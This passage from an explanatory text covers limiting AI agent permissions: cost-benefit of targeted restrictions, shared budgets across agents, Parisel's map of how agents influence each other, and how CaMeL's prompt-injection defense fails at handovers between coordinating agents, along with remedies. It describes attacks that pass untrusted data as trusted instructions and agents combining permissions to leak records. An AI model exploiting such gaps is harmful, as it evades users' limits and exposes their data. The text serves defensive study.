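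A restriction can reduce task completion much less if it applies only where the danger is. In the first example, if all the serious harm came from one task in ten, such as those that touch live data, the developer could restrict only those tasks. If completion on them fell by the same 10 points, the average loss would be 1 point instead of 10. The restriction would prevent the same harm, so it would be worthwhile if each harm were at least as bad as losing 1.1 completed tasks. Progent gets a similar advantage by fitting its rules to each task, which may be why it reduces completion so little.

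The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A company under pressure from faster rivals is hurt by every task its agent can't complete, but it may not have to pay for harm to people who never chose to use the agent.

### Several agents with separate limits

The $50 cap on the cheesecake assistant applies to each agent separately, so if the user sends out ten such assistants, they can spend $500 without any of them breaking a rule. The user can prevent this by giving all ten a shared budget. Other permissions are harder to limit across agents, because no simple total captures their combined effect.

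Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another can read the shared folder and send email. Neither can leak the records alone, so a review of each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong, but together they can send the records to anyone. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such combinations by mapping which agents can influence which. One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the map readable, Parisel includes only links whose potential impact is above a threshold the organisation sets. An agent's real reach is then everything that can be done by it or by any agent it can influence, directly or through others.

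The map also shows which agents hold no sensitive permissions but can approve them for others. Parisel's theory hasn't been tested experimentally, and it is cautious in that a link means one agent can possibly influence another, not that it can control it. In a company where most agents can message each other, nearly every agent may seem to reach nearly everything unless the threshold is high enough to exclude unimportant links.

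Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail when it protects each agent in a team separately. In their tests, a coordinating agent took the user's request and passed parts of it to specialised agents. The coordinator and any agent that fetched outside data both treated that data as untrusted. But when the coordinator included the data in a request to another agent, that agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL did so at such a handover. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any team of two or more separately protected agents with a source of untrusted data can fail in this way.

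The remedy is to make agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, so that the receiving agent plans without seeing the data. This reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. It lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Another remedy is to treat the whole team as one agent. Shi and colleagues put a single set of Progent's rules around a coordinator and six specialists, and the rules stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. This is practical when all the agents work for the same user, but much harder when they belong to different companies, each of which sets its own limits and can't see the others'. Surapani and colleagues describe how, as a task passes along such a chain, the last agent can end up acting with broader permissions than the user meant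 to give the first. They list limiting combined permissions among the main unsolved problems.
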